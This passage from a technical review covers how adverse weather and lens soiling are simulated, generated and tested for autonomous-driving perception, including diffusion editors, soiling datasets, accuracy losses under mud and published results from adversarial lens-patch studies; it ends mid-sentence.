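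Ning and colleagues condition their model on the clear video itself, since depth and edges don't record the colour of a car, and a snowbank or puddle has outlines that the clear scene lacks. *WeatherDiffusion* (2025) first separates an image into maps of its material, geometry and lighting, then generates a new image from these maps and a description of the weather.

### Cyclone and the missing pairs

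*Cyclone* (2026) presents a diffusion model, trained without paired data, that can edit driving scenes to show several kinds of weather. Its training combines cycle consistency, the principle behind CycleGAN, with knowledge from image-text models, which link pictures to words such as "fog". The developers also trained a video model to reproduce these edits, a process called distillation, so that the weather stays consistent between frames.

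Diffusion models are hard to train without pairs because step 2 above adds noise to the desired result, and unpaired data contain no snowy version of the clear street. *Bootstrap Your Generator* (2026) points out that the network then has no noisy target to take as input and no correct direction to compare its prediction with. The paper instead trains the editing model on its own predictions, with guidance from the image generator on which that model is based.

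Cycle consistency then serves as a check, as in CycleGAN. CycleNet (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) applied it to pretrained diffusion models. *HorizonWeaver* (2026), another editor for driving scenes, uses one network for both directions, with a text instruction for each.

This check can miss errors that matter for labels. If the model adds a parked car along with the snow and removes both when converting the image back, the penalty is zero, but the snowy image contains an unlabelled car. With dense fog, as with opaque mud in CycleGAN, the penalty pushes the model towards a layer that is slightly too thin.

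According to its abstract, *Cyclone* preserves the structure of scenes better than existing methods and consistently improves several perception tasks. The abstract gives no figures, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

A car can record real pairs by driving the same route many times. *HorizonComposer* (2026) matches such drives from the Boreas dataset by camera position and direction, which yields 33,750 pairs of videos in different conditions. Either video can serve as the input, so the pairs provide 67,500 training examples. The traffic differs within a pair even though the buildings match, so a model could learn that vehicles may change along with the weather.

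### Learning from real storms

RealWeather makes its own pairs. Its input is a driving video with a text description of the weather, and its output is the same drive in rain, snow, fog or a mixture of them. It can also clear the weather away. Ning and colleagues started from Cosmos-Predict2.5, an NVIDIA video model, and trained it on 7,000 videos of bad weather and 1,000 of clear weather:

1. An image editor removes the weather from the first frame of a real storm video. A second generator extends this clear look over a two-second clip, guided by depth, edges and the positions of lanes and road users.
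2. The main model learns to turn 4,000 of these artificial clear clips back into the real storms.
3. It then adds weather to 1,000 real clear videos, and these pairs teach it to remove weather.
4. The model now clears real storm videos itself, with more natural glare and motion blur than the artificial clips. It trains on 3,000 of these improved pairs.

The model is meant to learn from real weather at every stage. Without the last two steps, it sometimes treated sun glare in real footage as weather and generated unnatural precipitation there.

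Fog is a weak point of this approach because an image editor cannot recover what real fog hid. The editor's instructions are to put plain sky there and not add buildings. The first training pairs therefore contain few examples of a visible building disappearing into fog, and the model might leave too many distant objects visible.

A final round of training rewards the model for keeping objects unchanged. A segmentation network marks lane markings, vehicles and pedestrians in the input and output, and the reward is the overlap between the two sets of masks, measured as intersection over union (IoU). The average IoU rose from 0.54 to 0.69. For two masks of equal size, that is a rise from about 70% to 82% in the share of each mask that overlaps the other. Some of the remaining mismatch may come from the segmentation network.

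Ning and colleagues calculate this reward on videos generated without a weather description, because snow or fog would change what the segmentation network can find. This separates the generator's mistakes from the effect of the weather, but it doesn't prove that objects stay equally intact when the model adds heavy snow.

A vision-language model rated the realism of the results at 4.99 out of 5, compared with 4.82 for AutoAWG. A score so close to the maximum does little to reveal the remaining faults. The evaluation covers realism, consistency and preservation of the scene but does not test whether the videos improve a detector.

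RealWeather also draws drops and moving wipers on the windscreen. This is realistic, but a tester can't choose rain in the air without drops on the glass, or specify where snow settles or puddles form. RealWeather generates 2.5 frames per second on eight high-end NVIDIA processors, so a 20-second clip at 25 frames per second takes more than three minutes.

### World models from NVIDIA and Waymo

A driving world model is a generator that has learned from large amounts of video how traffic scenes look and change. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA uses one to create training data from labels instead of editing a recording. The model's input is a simple animation that shows lane lines, traffic signs and boxes around road users from the camera's viewpoint. A language model rewrites the scene's description for rain, snow, fog or other conditions, and the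 world model generates a matching video. A second model can extend the front view to six cameras.

The team first trained the system on about 20,000 hours of driving video, then taught it to follow the animations with 750 hours of labelled recordings. The original lanes and boxes serve as labels for each generated video. Ren and colleagues added such videos to 2,000 real clips and trained a lane detector, which they tested on real recordings. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall:

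| Training data | All conditions | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real clips only | 0.532 | 0.458 | 0.524 |
| With conventional image effects | 0.546 | 0.483 | 0.551 |
| With generated videos | 0.566 | 0.506 | 0.572 |

The generated videos helped most in rain and fog. But conventional effects, which add rain, fog or darkness with simple pixel changes, achieved about half that gain with a fraction of the computation.

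The advantage also shrinks as the amount of real data grows. Ren and colleagues scored three-dimensional object detection with a form of average precision that tolerates some error in distance. Adding generated videos raised the score in fog from 0.265 to 0.308 with 2,000 real clips, and from 0.418 to 0.442 with 20,000. The extra real clips improved the score far more than the generated ones did. In a test with all six cameras, adding as many generated clips as real ones slightly lowered the score in fog, from 0.320 to 0.317.

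*The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a system based on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. The system generates matching camera and lidar data. Engineers can change the weather with a text prompt, rearrange the traffic or send the simulated car along a new route. The published examples include snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, a flooded cul-de-sac and a tornado. The system can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would record. The announcement gives no figures for the accuracy of the generated weather or its effect on perception.

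Changing only the appearance of a recorded drive leaves the car braking and turning as it did on a dry road. *muSync-GS* (2026) instead links changes in weather to tyre grip and the motion of the camera. This link matters more when testing whether the vehicle can stop in time than when testing single images.

### When the old labels no longer fit

If a generator erases a pedestrian from an image but the label remains, a detector trained on that image learns to report a person where there is none. In a test, a detector that correctly reports no pedestrian is scored as having missed one. If the generator adds a pedestrian that has no label, a correct detection counts as a false alarm.

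Hu and colleagues tested AutoAWG by running a trained detector on generated versions of nuScenes scenes and scoring it against the original labels. The mAP was 35.5% on the original images, 33.8% on AutoAWG's versions, and 18.2% on those from MagicDrive-V2, which generates scenes from boxes and maps. AutoAWG's drop was larger on rainy scenes, from 34.4% to 29.3%.

A drop of this kind has two possible causes. If the generated rain hides a cyclist, the lower score is a valid test result, but if the generator has distorted the cyclist, the image should be discarded. Running the detector on scenes regenerated in their original weather would help to separate the two, because any loss would then come from the generator.

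The generated images were still accurate enough to help with training. Adding them to the nuScenes training data raised the detector's mAP from 35.5% to 37.5%. The researchers did not break this result down by weather, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from rainy scenes.

Automatic filters catch only some of the errors. In NVIDIA's pipeline, a vision-language model checks for objects that vanish or change shape and rejects 3% of the videos. Its instructions cover only the generated video and don't mention the labels, so it might detect a pedestrian who disappears halfway through but would miss one who was absent from the start. Comparing the detected objects with the original boxes would be a better check, although heavy weather makes that comparison less reliable.

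### Finding the pixels that changed

Labelling the added dirt is a separate problem. Subtracting the clean image from the generated one doesn't isolate the dirt, because compression into latents slightly alters the whole picture and the model may also change its colours. Sinha, Kühn and Weinmann (2026) conclude in *Curating Synthetic Data for Task-Specific Visual Perception* that annotation accuracy limits generative training data more than image quality does.

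The evidence for these models comes mainly from industrial inspection. SynSur used a diffusion model to insert defects into pictures of intact surfaces and produced 420 labelled images in about eight hours of processor time. A segmentation network outlined compact pits reliably but failed on thin, faint scratches. Mud on a lens may likewise be easier to outline than dust, because a thin film lacks the clear boundary of a dark lump.

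For pits, generated images could replace about half of the real ones in a training set of fixed size without lowering average precision by more than 0.02. Adding generated scratches to a full set of real images slightly lowered the score. The detector had already reached 0.995 on that task, so the result doesn't show whether poor labels caused the drop.

Inpainting limits the uncertainty by letting the model change only the area inside a given mask. *Multi-Conditioned Diffusion Synthesis of Sand Boils for Low-Resource Earthen-Levee Inspection* (2026) applies a version with soft edges. For dirt, the blending formula would then apply to the latents at each denoising step:

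latents = M × generated + (1 − M) × original with noise

Here the mask M only marks where dirt is allowed, and the model may leave part of that area clean. If the mask covers 1,000 pixels and the model puts mud on only 700 of them, the IoU between the mask and the mud is 0.7. Sinha and colleagues describe how SynSur had to use the inpainting mask as the label for scratches, despite this error.

### Diffusion models for dirty lenses

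As of December 2026, no research group appears to have published a diffusion generator for lens soiling that also supplies soiling masks accurate enough to use as labels. *A Static-to-Temporal Framework for Interpretable Camera Lens Soiling Severity Estimation* (2026) comes closest, with a generator based on the image model Stable Diffusion that produces sequences of soiled images. The paper does not use these sequences to label single frames, because dirt that looks plausible may not have a reliable severity. It uses them only to train a soiling monitor to give steadier readings over time, and takes its labels for individual images from WoodScape.

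Tests that need a mask still rely on other methods, such as the GAN pipeline of Uřičář and colleagues, the adjustable dirt patches of *Occluded nuScenes* and the rule-based water drops of Eberhardt.

Editing a video one frame at a time can cause flicker. The diffusion model starts each frame from different random noise, so a patch of mud could change shape 25 times a second. Video models reduce flicker by generating many frames together. AutoAWG also starts each new segment from the last frame of the previous one. Over a long video, its Fréchet Inception Distance worsened by 8.4, compared with 19.2 and 28.1 for two earlier models.

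A generated video can look smooth and still show dirt moving incorrectly. As a car drives forward, the scene spreads outwards from the point where the road meets the horizon, while dried mud on the lens stays on the same pixels. Some training data could teach a model to move both. For example, AutoAWG turns still photographs from ACDC, many of which contain drops on the lens, into short videos by gradually zooming in on that point. The zoom doubles the size of everything by the final frame, so a drop that starts 100 pixels from the centre of the zoom ends up 200 pixels away and twice as wide. RealWeather has an advantage because it learns from real videos, in which drops stay in place on the glass until the wiper or airflow moves them.

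### Combining simulation with generation

Sinha and colleagues propose a hybrid in which a simulation determines where the effect appears and a generative model then makes it look real. *WeatherEdit*, by Qian, Li and colleagues, already uses a similar division for weather. A diffusion model changes the background, for example by covering it with snow, and a separate three-dimensional model adds falling particles with adjustable severity. CascadeRS instead builds its rain and wet roads entirely from explicit rules.

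For lens soiling, the simulation could draw a mask with edges that suit the aperture and the distance to the glass, then blend in simple mud. A diffusion model would refine the colour and texture inside the mask, and the program would restore the original pixels everywhere else. The program could reuse one result for dried mud in every frame, but water drops would need new contents in each frame.

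The generative step could still make the labels inaccurate by thinning the mud or shifting its edges. Sinha and colleagues faced this trade-off when restoring old colour photographs that had spreading green stains. Generated stains looked more plausible, but the researchers preferred simulated ones because the restoration network required the exact location of the damage. Training a network to find dirt on a lens also requires exact locations, so slightly artificial mud with an exact mask may be better training material than realistic mud with uncertain edges.

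## How much accuracy is lost when the lens is dirty

Measured losses from a dirty lens range from almost nothing to nearly 80% of the clean score, depending on the kind of dirt, its position and the task. The segmentation network trained on clean WoodScape images lost 39% under generated mud. Newer experiments vary one factor at a time: the contaminant, its distance from the lens, the amount of mud or the combination of sensors.

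### Real mud, water and condensation on glass

The best evidence with real contaminants comes from CLP, the set of 300 static scenes that Park and colleagues photographed through clean and dirty glass plates. Each scene has one contaminant (mud, water drops or condensation) and a pair of images, one clean and one soiled, with the plate at each of four distances from the lens (0, 1, 3 and 5 cm). Four annotators labelled 114 classes of object. The networks were trained on 240 scenes and tested on the other 60.

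Clean glass had almost no effect. For the four networks that Park and colleagues checked, it changed the mIoU by at most 0.6 percentage points, so the losses below come from the contaminants. The scores are mIoU for SoMA, a network that had trained only on photographs taken without any glass:

| Distance from lens to glass | Clean | Water drops | Condensation | Mud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 57.4% | 55.2% | 32.7% | 36.1% |
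| 1 cm | 57.6% | 51.9% | 36.9% | 33.5% |
| 3 cm | 57.2% | 51.8% | 37.2% | 25.2% |
| 5 cm | 57.5% | 51.5% | 35.5% | 22.5% |

At 5 cm, SoMA lost 10% of its clean score with water drops, 38% with condensation and 61% with mud. Mud reduced its pixel accuracy less, from 82.5% to 53.5%, presumably because large areas such as walls and floors dominate that score.

These percentages are approximate. Each scene has only one contaminant, so the mud column covers different scenes from the water column, and the clean column covers all of them. Another network, DINOv2, scored higher through water drops than through clean glass at every distance (56.0% against 53.3% at 0 cm). Water on the lens is unlikely to help, so the wet scenes were probably easier. Clean photographs of the muddy scenes already exist, and scoring them separately would allow clean and muddy results to be compared on the same scenes.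 Each contaminant also has only about 20 test scenes on average. A rare class may appear in only one or two of them, so a single lump of mud over a kettle can greatly change the score for kettles.

Some objects were easier to recognise through mud than others. In a class-by-class comparison of four networks, keyboards scored between 54% and 91% and cables between 8% and 28%, while three of the four networks scored below 2% for pens. On a road, mud might therefore reduce accuracy more for posts and bicycle frames than for cars. But the comparison includes no clean-lens scores for keyboards, cables or pens, and a pen is hard to outline even through a clean lens.

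### Does distance matter, or only position and coverage?

Moving the glass away from the lens made mud much more harmful. All eight networks scored lower on muddy images at every step, losing 33% to 44% of their score between 0 and 5 cm. The comparison is sound because the scenes and plates are the same at each distance. However, Park and colleagues note that the position and coverage of contamination often matter more than its distance.

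The two findings are compatible because the remark is about differences between individual photographs, each with its own splash of mud, whereas the table averages over the splashes. Suppose three muddy plates give scores of 50%, 35% and 20% at 0 cm, and 36%, 21% and 6% at 5 cm. Each plate scores 14 points lower at 5 cm, but the plates differ from one another by up to 30 points. Position and coverage then explain most of the variation, even though distance has a large and consistent effect.

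The remark also rests on a different measure, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the brightness of two images pixel by pixel. A smudge covering part of a blank wall in the image can lower the PSNR as much as one covering a cup, but only the second is likely to make a network miss an object.

The increase with distance fits the geometry of the aperture, since mud close to the lens casts a broad, faint shadow and mud further away hides small areas completely. A network can often recognise a dimmed object, but it gets no image information from behind an opaque spot. But moving the plate also changes the coverage. The camera looks through a larger area of glass at 5 cm, and Park and colleagues show examples in which the muddy regions change position and size. CLP has masks for the objects but none for the mud, so it can't be used to separate the effect of opacity from the effect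 of coverage.

In a vehicle test, testers should place the dirt at the same distance from the lens as the real cover, because mud directly on the lens would understate the loss for a camera that sits a few centimetres behind glass. Distance matters less for condensation, which lowered SoMA's score by a similar amount at 1, 3 and 5 cm and by somewhat more at 0 cm.

### Cleaning the image before segmentation

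Image restoration did almost nothing for recognition in CLP. Park and colleagues passed the contaminated photographs through a restoration network before segmentation, and averaged the results over all contaminants and distances:

| Segmentation network | No restoration | Restored with DiffUIR | Restored with NAFNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 45.4% | 45.4% | 43.6% |
| Mask2Former | 33.4% | 33.6% | 33.5% |

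The paper describes the result for Mask2Former as an improvement, but 0.2 points on 60 scenes is too little to count as one. DINOv2's pixel accuracy fell from 78.6% to 74.2% with either restoration network. Restored images can look better without being more useful, because a restoration network has to estimate what was behind the mud and may fill in a smooth surface where there was a cup.

A more capable segmentation network made a bigger difference. DINOv2, an image encoder trained on a very large and varied collection of photographs, had the highest average score of the eight, at 45.4%. (The paper's text gives 47.4%, but its individual results support the 45.4% in the table.) SoMA, which builds on the same encoder, came second with 43.7%, although its training included no contaminated images. DAFormer, the better of two networks trained with unlabelled contaminated images, reached only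 about 30%. It started from a smaller encoder, so the gap doesn't show that training with contaminated images is useless.

These figures do not predict how well a car's cameras would perform, because the images were taken with a smartphone, which lacks a fisheye camera's optics, and show cups, keyboards, fire extinguishers and car door handles instead of moving traffic. The training set is also small for 114 classes. SoMA's average rose from 37.1% with three quarters of the scenes to 43.7% with all of them, so more data would probably have raised the scores further. The harm from mud with increasing distance appeared in all eight networks, so it is more likely to apply to cars than any single percentage.

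### Ten levels of mud in simulated traffic

CLP has several contaminants but no scale for the amount of each. *Performance Degradation of Object Detection Neural Networks Under Natural Visual Contamination*, a study from Széchenyi István University in Hungary, provides one for mud. The researchers used the driving simulator aiSim to create six scenes: a car park, a roundabout, a city centre, a snowy main road, and a residential street in dry weather and in rain. The clean versions contain 7,288 images. Each image has ten muddy counterparts, about 72,880 in all, with mud ranging from thin smears to opaque patches.

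The simulator's makers do not disclose how it generates mud, so the researchers measured the result. They converted each clean-soiled pair to greyscale and counted a pixel as dirty if its brightness differed by more than a fixed threshold:

dirtiness = number of dirty pixels / number of all pixels

The formula is easy to reproduce, but its result depends on the background. Opaque mud of brightness 60 changes a patch of sky from 210 to 60, a difference of 150. In front of dark asphalt of brightness 70, the same mud makes a difference of only 10. With a threshold of 30, the formula would count the mud in front of the sky but not the mud in front of the road, even though both block the view.

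The test included six families of detectors: YOLOv8, YOLO-World, YOLO-NAS, YOLO11, YOLO12 and RT-DETR. Each comes in several sizes, and all had trained on COCO, with no further training on simulated scenes or mud. The researchers scored only pedestrians and vehicles. They combined four scores (mAP@50, mAP@50:95, recall and F1) into a robustness index:

robustness index = 1 − average of (clean score − muddy score) / clean score

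If the four scores fall by 10%, 20%, 25% and 5%, the average loss is 15% and the index is 0.85. An index of 1 means no loss. The index can exceed 1, for instance if mud hides something the detector used to mistake for a pedestrian.

In every family, this index fell as dirtiness increased, apart from small bumps. YOLO11 scored highest at nearly all levels of dirtiness. The smallest versions of YOLOv8, YOLO11 and YOLO12 lost the most, while medium-sized versions came close to the largest ones. The smallest versions also lost the most in absolute points, so their larger relative loss is not only an effect of dividing by a low clean score. YOLO-World, which can search for objects described in words, was an exception, as its loss in recall grew again in the largest version.

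The size effect matters for cars because their computers have to process many images per second, which favours small networks. A small detector may perform well enough on clean images but fall behind larger versions once the lens is dirty. This study alone can't establish how large that gap would be on a road, because its pedestrians and vehicles are computer graphics, which may be somewhat harder for detectors trained on photographs to recognise even without dirt on the lens.

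### Dirt near the centre of the image

Several families did markedly worse at about 12% dirtiness than at the levels just below and above it. The simulator had placed the mud at random, and at this level more of it happened to lie near the middle of the image.

To measure how close the dirt was to the centre of the image, the researchers gave each pixel a weight that falls with distance from the centre, following a bell curve. Their centre concentration index is the weight of the dirty pixels divided by the weight of all pixels. For example, if an image is divided into nine equal tiles, and the middle tile has weight 1 and the other eight have weight 0.2 each, the total is 2.6. Mud covering the middle tile gives an index of 1/2.6 = 0.38, while mud covering a corner tile gives 0.2/2.6 = 0.08, although both cover a ninth of the image. The index peaked at about 12% dirtiness, the same level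 at which detection dipped.

The explanation is plausible, because distant vehicles on a straight road appear small and near the middle of a forward view. The evidence is thin, though, consisting mainly of one dip that coincides with one peak. Other properties of the mud, such as its opacity, could also have differed at that level. The bell curve also seems to be very narrow. One published example has mud on 0.35% of the pixels and an index of 0.22, which is possible under the formula only if the curve's standard deviation is at most about 45 pixels in an image 1,280 pixels wide. The index would then cover a small spot in the exact middle of the image and leave out most of the road.

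A direct test would move a patch of mud of fixed size and opacity across the image and record the score at each position. It should also take into account what the camera is for. Dirt in the middle of the image may be worst for a long-range camera, but a fisheye camera used to detect children behind a bumper needs a clear view of the ground next to the car.

### Dirt on cars with several sensors

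Most automated vehicles combine several cameras, often with lidar or radar, so a dirty lens removes only part of the information. *Occluded nuScenes* makes it possible to test such combinations, because it degrades six cameras around a car and supplies programs that remove or disturb lidar and radar points. Its formula for camera dirt differs from the usual blending:

dirty image = clean image + α × (layer 1 + layer 2 + layer 3), limited to the range 0 to 255

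The layers are randomly placed patterns of patches, and α sets their strength, from 0.1 (light) to 0.3 (heavy). Suppose the three layers add up to 600 at a spot where two neighbouring pixels have brightness 100 and 180. At α = 0.1 the pixels become 160 and 240, so the difference between them is unchanged. At α = 0.3 both exceed the limit of 255 and are set to it, so nothing of the scene remains there. The formula therefore preserves contrast until pixels reach the limit and then erases it, whereas real mud reduces contrast gradually as it thickens.

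The three levels are therefore harsher than their numbers suggest. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 if they are identical. It fell by the following amounts:

| Type of soiling | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Water blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

Light dirt changes an image about as much as the strongest water blur, and the first two levels of water blur have nearly the same effect. A claim that a detector "withstands moderate soiling" therefore means little without the type of soiling and the test used. The shape of the dirt alone doesn't determine how much the image changes either. Soiling patterns taken from WoodScape lowered SSIM by only 0.074, because the program blurs the image inside them instead of covering it.

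Three networks that turn the views around the car into a map or a list of objects lost accuracy on the degraded data. SimpleBEV's IoU for vehicles fell from 47.4% to 34.3%, a relative loss of 28%. BEVCar, which adds radar, fell from 70.9% to 60.1% mIoU for road layout (a 15% relative loss), and BEVFusion, which adds lidar, fell from 56.6% to 48.6% mAP for objects (14%). The tasks and metrics differ, so the smaller losses may not be due to radar and lidar. Each network also has only one degraded score, with no breakdown by type or level of soiling, so the results don't show how the loss of accuracy increases with the amount of dirt.

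In *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025), BEVFusion held up reasonably well when only the cameras were degraded, but did much worse when 90% of the lidar points were removed. On clean data it scored 64.7% mAP with lidar alone and 68.5% with both sensors. Because the cameras add only 3.8 points, the network loses little accuracy when they get dirty. This is reassuring for locating vehicles, but the scores don't cover recognising the colour of a traffic light, which lidar can't do.

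Dirt often lands on a lens suddenly, for example when a lorry throws up a splash, but the tests so far apply it to every frame. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit that adds faults to a chosen run of frames. It has 41 routines for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar, each with four levels of severity, and it labels every frame with the fault it contains. The toolkit could help measure how much accuracy is lost, but the paper gives only example images of the faults and no accuracy scores.

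### Finding the car's position through a dirty lens

A car also uses its cameras to work out where it is. Simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) tracks points from frame to frame and calculates the camera's path from their movement. In *SLAM Adversarial Lab*, Hefny, Dantu and Ko (2026) tested how soiling affects SLAM by drawing dark spots with soft edges over recorded videos. The spots stay on the same pixels, as dried mud does. Where two spots overlap, the program uses the more opaque one, because adding them would make the overlap unrealistically black.

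The table gives the typical distance between the estimated and true paths, averaged over three runs. The street scene is a short section of KITTI, and the indoor scene is from the TUM dataset.

| System and scene | No soiling | 15 spots | 40 spots | 80 spots | 150 spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORB-SLAM3, street | 13.3 cm | 14.3 cm | 14.2 cm | 14.2 cm | 13.4 cm |
| GigaSLAM, street | 27.5 cm | 25.7 cm | 28.0 cm | 26.7 cm | 28.0 cm |
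| ORB-SLAM3, indoors | 1.0 cm | 1.0 cm | 1.1 cm | 1.2 cm | 6.0 cm |
| MASt3R-SLAM, indoors | 1.7 cm | 1.8 cm | 1.8 cm | 3.1 cm | 2.2 cm |

On the street, soiling barely affected these two systems, but it raised the error of a third, S3PO-GS, by 33% at 150 spots. Localisation probably tolerates dirt better than detection because it can use any fixed points in the scene. If mud hides half of them, the other half may still be enough to work out the path, whereas detecting a pedestrian requires a view of that particular pedestrian.

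Accuracy can drop abruptly as a lens gets dirtier. Indoors, ORB-SLAM3 performed almost as well with 80 spots on the lens as with none, but its error increased fivefold at 150. Hefny and colleagues locate such thresholds by testing the midpoint between a level that passes and a level that fails, keeping the half that contains the change, and repeating. They used this method on fog at night, where ORB-SLAM3's error was 0.3 m at a visibility of 24 m and 28 m at a visibility of 21 m. They haven't reported a similar search for soiling, which would also need a better unit, since the number of spots isn't a precise measure of how dirty a lens is.

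The position of the dirt matters here too. In the indoor video, soiling cut the average number of matched points from 207 to 115, but the remaining points lasted longer, 121 frames instead of 106. Hefny and colleagues suggest that the spots had covered weak points that the system would soon have lost anyway.

Soiling increased the error far more when combined with rain. For S3PO-GS, heavy soiling alone raised the error by 33% and extreme rain alone by 23%, but the two together raised it by 243%. For GigaSLAM, the increases were 2%, 189% and 283%. A system can therefore look acceptable in separate tests of a dirty lens and a rainy road but not when the two occur together, as they often do on real roads.

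### Average dirt and the worst possible dirt

Most of these experiments place dirt at random and average the results, which can hide a rare but serious failure. Suppose mud can land in 25 places on the lens. In 24 of them, a detector still finds a pedestrian 90% of the time, and in the other one it never does. The average detection rate is 24 × 90% / 25, or 86.4%, which looks like a minor loss.

A test that samples dirt patterns at random may miss the ones that cause serious failures. If one pattern in 1,000 causes such a failure, a test of 100 random patterns has about a 90% chance (0.999^100) of including none of them. A fleet that makes 10,000 trips with independently soiled lenses would encounter about ten such patterns.

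Research on deliberate attacks shows how far the worst case can be from the average. In 2021, Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues, in *The Translucent Patch*, compared random translucent spots on a camera lens with the same number of spots arranged to hide stop signs. The camera filmed driving videos on a screen, and a YOLOv5 detector looked for eight kinds of object:

| Spots on the lens | Stop signs missed | Other objects missed |
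|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.6% | 19.3% |
| Arranged to hide stop signs | 42.3% | 21.5% |

The detector missed twice as many stop signs, while its results for everything else hardly changed. An overall score would mostly hide this. If all eight classes counted equally, the average share of missed objects would rise only from 19.4% to 24.1%. In most scenes the detector eventually found the sign, but so late that a car would have had little time to respond.

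These spots were coloured and printed, so they didn't look much like dirt. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AdvLensPolluter*, consider an attacker who imitates mud spots, stains and raindrops. Natural contamination is so common on vehicle cameras that nobody is likely to suspect sabotage. The attacker wants the vehicle to overlook one kind of object, such as stop signs, but still detect others, such as cars, so that the system seems to be working. In digital and physical experiments, detection accuracy for the chosen objects fell by more than 60%, with minimal effect on the rest.

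Damage to the glass can have a similar effect on other tasks. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) found that a small scratch can shift a network's distance estimates. The scratch looks like ordinary wear, and the streak of light it causes resembles flare from an old or dirty lens.

How much the attack results matter for ordinary driving is debatable, because a pattern that an attacker has carefully worked out may almost never occur by accident. The results show what a modest amount of contamination can do, but not how often it will. Even a lens with little dirt on it is not necessarily safe, and a detector that performs well on cars may still miss stop signs through the same lens.

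A test of natural soiling can take this into account without building an attack. Testers can report results for each class and for the worst few percent of patterns alongside the average. They can also move the same realistic lump of dirt over a grid of positions, including those that cover a pedestrian or a sign for several seconds as the car approaches. A computer search for the most harmful pattern is also useful, provided it stays within the sizes, shapes and soft edges that real dirt forms on that camera. If the worst pattern in this range is only slightly worse than the average, random tests are probably adequate. If it is much worse, testers need to find out how often real lenses come close to it, which requires photographs of dirty lenses from ordinary driving.

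## Accuracy in simulated and real bad weather

A simulated fog test helps a carmaker only if the networks that perform poorly in it also perform poorly in real fog. The evidence on this comes from corruption benchmarks, which apply fog, snow or frost filters to clear photographs, and from real-weather datasets, which contain photographs taken in real storms, fog and snow.

*Improving Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model against Weather Corruption* (2024) gives two reasons for preferring filters that add simulated weather to clear images. Recordings of severe weather are scarce, and they come from different cities and vehicles than the clear images used to train networks. A low score in a snowstorm may therefore be due to unfamiliar streets rather than the snow. When a filter adds snow to a clear image, any drop in score is due to the added snow, but that snow may affect the network differently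 from real snow.

### Filters with graded severity

Most corruption benchmarks follow ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019 to test networks that classify everyday photographs. It has 15 filters, each with five levels of severity. Snow, frost, fog and brightness imitate weather and light, and the rest add noise, blur or digital faults such as heavy compression. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) applied the filters to object detection and driving, and its test sets included a version of Cityscapes.

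The filters imitate weather crudely. They work on images that contain no distance information, so the fog filter obscures a car 5 m away about as much as one 100 m away. The frost filter overlays a semi-transparent picture of frost on the scene. None of the 15 filters imitates rain, and the severity levels have no physical unit, so a tester cannot convert "fog, level 3" into metres of visibility.

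Newer benchmarks adapt the idea to particular systems, as *Hidden Hazards* does for driving decisions and *Occluded nuScenes* does for six-camera networks. Their severity scales are as arbitrary as the original one, so scores from different benchmarks cannot be compared.

In *CrowdCC*, Hasan and Peng (2026) built a benchmark for counting people in crowds, and they dealt carefully with two problems that driving tests also face. They kept the contrast, brightness and colour saturation of their artificial rain and snow within the ranges they found in photographs of real weather. They also removed people from the labels when a filter hid them completely, so that a network would not lose points for missing people who weren't visible.

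Across 26 networks, haze raised the average counting error by 84%, lens flare by 66% and cast shadows by 12%. These results don't establish that haze is more dangerous than flare. Hasan and Peng point out that their levels are ordered within each filter but not equally difficult across filters. With slightly thinner haze or stronger flare, the ranking could have been different.

### Photographs from real fog, rain and snow

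The usual real-weather test for segmentation is *ACDC* (Sakaridis et al., 2021), which has 4,006 images divided equally between fog, rain, snow and night. Each image comes with pixel labels and a photograph of the same place in normal conditions. It also has a mask that separates clear areas from those where the content is uncertain, so a tester can tell whether a network overlooked something visible, such as a kerb, or failed where there was little to see.

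Scores on ACDC depend heavily on a network's training data. In *Semantic Prism* (2026), several fairly small networks trained only on clear Cityscapes images reached about 46% to 50% mIoU. Larger networks trained on the same clear street images do far better if they start from an encoder pretrained on a huge, varied set of images. *SoMA* (2024) reports 71.7%, and the SIFR network in *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (2026) averages 72.8% over the four conditions.

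Training on bad-weather images raises scores a little further. In *ICM*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached 75.7% by also using unlabelled bad-weather images. With labelled images, an efficient network reached 75.1% in *LiDSeg* (2026), and the larger network Rein reached 78.3% in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025). The Rein score also includes clear weather, and the scores come from different parts of the dataset, so differences of one or two points mean little.

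Accuracy in bad weather has improved greatly since the early weather simulations. RobustNet (2021) scored 56% in rain and 50% in snow after training on clear images, while SIFR scores 74% and 75%. The heavy losses that Halder, Tremblay and colleagues measured with older networks are therefore out of date as absolute figures.

Night remains much harder than bad weather. After training only on labelled images from clear conditions, Rein scored 78.6% on clear images, between 77.0% and 83.5% in daytime fog, rain and snow, and 57.8% at night. An average over all four ACDC conditions, which include night, therefore understates how well networks cope with daytime weather. Some of the weather scores are higher than the clear score probably because the groups of images show different streets, some easier than others, and not because weather improves recognition. Comparing each bad-weather image with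 a clear image of the same scene would largely remove this effect.

Even accuracy on one set of real photographs can be a poor predictor of accuracy on another. In *Bridging the Generalization Gap in Adverse Weather Segmentation*, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe their entry to a competition that used images from fixed outdoor cameras in seven countries. They held back 103 scenes to compare networks during development, and the organisers scored the final versions on 38 other scenes. SegFormer-B5 and an early version of their own network both reached 65.7% mIoU on the held-back scenes. On the organisers' scenes, SegFormer-B5 fell to 49.9% and their network to 59.9%.

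A tie became a ten-point gap, although all the bad weather in the final test was real. With only 38 scenes, a few unusual views could explain part of the gap. The team had also matched its artificial training weather to the mix of conditions in the final test, which may have helped. Still, there is no reason to expect a simulation to predict road performance more precisely than real photographs do.

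### Three standards for a synthetic test

People who call a synthetic test realistic may mean any of three things:

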